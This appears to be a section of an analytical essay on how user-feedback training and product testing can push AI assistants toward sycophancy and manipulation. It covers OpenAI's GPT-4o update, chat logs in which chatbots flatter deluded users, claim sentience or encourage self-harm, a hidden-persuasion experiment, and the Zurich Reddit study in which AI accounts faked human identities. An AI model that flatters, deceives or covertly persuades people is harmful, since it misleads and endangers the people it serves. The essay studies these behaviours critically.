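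The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured success much as the new reward did, by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training makes replies more pleasing but worse for users, a test of whether users are pleased will show an improvement. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbots also did well on standard tests while giving some users harmful advice.

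This is the most direct evidence so far that ratings from real users can push a deployed assistant toward telling people what they want to hear. It isn't proof, because OpenAI changed several things at once and its account doesn't compare otherwise identical models with and without the ratings. The case also doesn't look much like the prosecutor's, since OpenAI had no particular belief it wanted users to hold and its model wasn't withholding a fact. It matches the theory only in its learning loop, which ran in a few large steps, with GPT-4o receiving five major updates in about a year.

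Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, let some users opt in to try early versions, and publish each update's known limitations. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

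Judging an assistant over a longer period helps only if users find out within that period that its advice was bad. A user who stays happy for years with an assistant that flatters her would count as a success whether the period is short or long.

### What developers say they optimize

Since that episode, ChatGPT has begun showing ads, and OpenAI says it still optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. Chatbot companies often say they don't optimize for time spent on their products, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026).

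Such a statement can be true of the training even if the system still learns from engagement. In 2025 OpenAI's A/B tests compared candidate models partly on how people used them. If a company releases whichever candidate people use most, its models will come to behave in ways that keep people talking, even if no reward signal ever included time spent. As Carroll and colleagues argued, the learner in such a case is the company's whole update process. A more informative promise would cover the measures a company uses to choose which model to release as well as those it uses in training. OpenAI's commitment to let qualitative concerns overrule good A/B results partly does this, but the company itself decides when a concern is serious enough.

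### Chat logs from users with delusions

Moore and colleagues studied long conversations that went badly, using chat logs from 19 people. Some had responded to a survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, others came through a support organization, and a few had already appeared in news stories. The researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. About half of the remaining logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot.

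The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The team read samples and wrote 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then applied the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 of its judgments, 78% matched the majority judgment of human raters. Two researchers checked every message that the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

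| What the message does | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarizes what the user said, to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot presents itself as sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims that other people admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

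The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with at least one sign of sycophancy at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures are less alarming than they sound because they include the summaries in the table's second row, which a good listener might also offer. The claims of grand significance are more informative. The researchers often saw the chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it and then tell the user how important it was. This is close to the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' model, where the chatbot returns the user's own opinions to her as evidence.

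When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10%. When they expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 17% of cases. The paper states twice that the chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases, but once gives the figure as 17%, possibly by confusing it with the figure for discouragement.

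When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation tended to be more than twice as long. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest in return. A company that rewarded long conversations might therefore train its model to declare love, if such declarations prolong conversations. The logs aren't enough to establish this, because someone who is already attached to a chatbot will probably both talk about love and keep talking.

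The study can't show that training on user feedback caused the delusions, either. Every participant had reported harm or come to attention because of it, and the study had no comparison group of people who used the same models without trouble. The logs contain no information about how developers trained those models. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model in OpenAI's failed update, but that model had existed for almost a year before the update and stayed in use after OpenAI withdrew the update. Sycophancy could come from other parts of training, such as ratings by paid workers, or from a model's tendency to continue a conversation in the spirit in which the user began it. Some participants might have developed delusions without a chatbot.

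A developer could separate these explanations by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether user ratings are used in training, then comparing how they respond to the opening messages of conversations like these. The developer would not need to expose anyone to the worse version. Until someone does this, the logs are useful mainly as a description of the harm. They are not evidence of how common it is, because the researchers chose logs that contained it.

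### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The users in these logs raised their own theories and feelings, so the chatbot only had to agree. A company that wants to promote its own view has to bring up the subject first. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well this works in everyday use.

Researchers built an assistant that offered web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the assistant to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The assistant was supposed to raise the subject only where it fit naturally, and at most once in a relevant conversation. Over the next eight weeks, participants earned money for holding at least ten conversations a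 week on any topic.

The hidden arguments shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants used the assistant without the hidden instruction and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey. This conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the effect was about 1 percentage point for the hidden arguments and 21 for the open conversation.

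One reason for the difference was that the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the users in the hidden-persuasion group had heard about it from the assistant. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the figure to 60%. If only those users changed their opinions, the effect on them averaged 0.057 standard deviations (the author's calculation). That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

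This result is reassuring about covert political persuasion, and it suggests that the large effects in the survey trials overstate what an assistant could achieve in ordinary use. However, the assistant followed a fixed instruction and didn't learn. The researchers did some of the learning themselves when they noticed the low exposure and redesigned the home page, and a company could do the same for years with far more users. The result is also weak evidence about shopping or health advice, where users raise the subject themselves and want a recommendation. Velez and colleagues found a larger effect, 0.17 standard deviations, when they paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to favor it, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

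### ChangeMyView and the question of consent

The participants in that experiment had signed up to use a research platform and were paid, although they didn't know what the assistant was trying to do. The members of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, hadn't signed up for any study. They post opinions for others to argue against and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates.

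Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the system worked. For each post, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model picked a winner in a tournament, and an account that appeared to be human posted it after a random delay. There were three versions of the system:

- A generic version saw no personal information.
- A personalized version received guesses about the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their posting history.
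- A "community aligned" version used a model trained on past comments that had won deltas.

Only the third version learned from users' reactions. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the success rates in the draft results were 18% for the personalized version, 17% for the generic one, and about 3% for human commenters. The AI's reported range was three to six times the human rate, which implies that the version trained on past successes came last, at around three times. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that imitating successful conversations helped little and that personal data added little.

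There is reason to be cautious about these rates. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, fewer than 8 per 100, so the draft's percentages must be based on only some of the comments. The human commenters also chose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in.

Many of the comments claimed a false identity, such as a rape victim, a trauma counselor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed found such claims in 43% of the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. A reader who believed that a comment came from a survivor of abuse would reasonably give it more weight than it deserved. The theory of imperfect receivers describes this kind of misplaced trust, which in this case the sender created.

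The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended, and the moderators told the members on April 26, 2025. The researchers said in a statement, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In one of their prompts, published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, they falsely told the profiling model that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

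The moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated members rather than just observing them. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, saying that the insights were important and the risks minimal, then said that the committee would review such studies more strictly. The researchers apologized, decided not to publish and, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, permanently stopped using the data. With Reddit's permission,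 however, the moderators released an archive of the AI comments, which allowed Jaidka and Ahmed to study them.

In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst lists conditions for doing research without asking participants first. The study must pose no more risk than daily life, it must be the only way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify it. As soon as possible afterward, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs the agreement of those who run it. Hurst thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably made the Zurich study too risky to meet the first condition, and she would have required the moderators' approval.

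Companies' routine product tests would also have trouble meeting these conditions. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update was safe enough to test on users, then acknowledged that behavior like the update's can raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance. Its public explanation didn't say who had been in the A/B test or offer those people a way to withdraw their ratings. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe no step for asking permission from the people who saw AdLlama's ads. A study published in 2014 altered the feeds of more than 689,000 Facebook users to influence their emotions. People argued at the time that the study complied with Facebook's data policy, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*.

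The Zurich experiment was worse in one important respect, because its subjects did not know they were talking to an AI, whereas ChatGPT users do and people who see an ad usually know it is an ad. But product tests can affect far more people, and they recur with each new version. Regret counts only the sender's losses, so it leaves out users' losses from these tests.

Companies could still run such tests with users' permission. A company could invite users to join a group that sometimes receives experimental versions, explain the kinds of changes it might try, and report the results to them afterward. OpenAI's opt-in testing is a step in this direction, but the company announced it as an addition to its other tests. Volunteers might react differently from other users, which would make the results less useful for predicting how others will respond.

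### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to get users' consent before testing persuasive messages. Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behavior and meet the Act's test of significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, as Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory notes.

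Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires bad intent. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, lawmakers changed the original proposal to cover harmful distortion that nobody intended. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also reads the guidelines as not requiring any human to have intended to deceive, as long as the system uses manipulative techniques. It is unclear when a habit that a model learned from user ratings would count as a "purposefully" manipulative technique.

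The requirement of significant harm excludes most ordinary product tests. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and says the assessment depends on factors such as severity, scale, cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected. Two more clicks per thousand views would be unlikely to qualify as significant harm. The guidelines also call the use of AI to personalize ads "not inherently manipulative", as Inside Privacy reports. An assistant that reinforced a user's delusions for months would come much closer to the threshold, because the harm is psychological and builds up over time.

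In DLA Piper's summary, "lawful persuasion" may appeal to reason and emotion, but it explains the system's objectives and how it works. This condition resembles the theory's requirement that receivers know the sender's rule. A platform that disclosed what it rewards its model for would partly meet DLA Piper's condition.

On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed a further law, the Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would turn the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Because it covers manipulative interfaces and addictive design, it is more relevant to systems that learn to hold people's attention than the AI Act's ban is. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet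 taken positions. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but leave open whether it would protect consumers well when they deal with AI agents or personalized prices.
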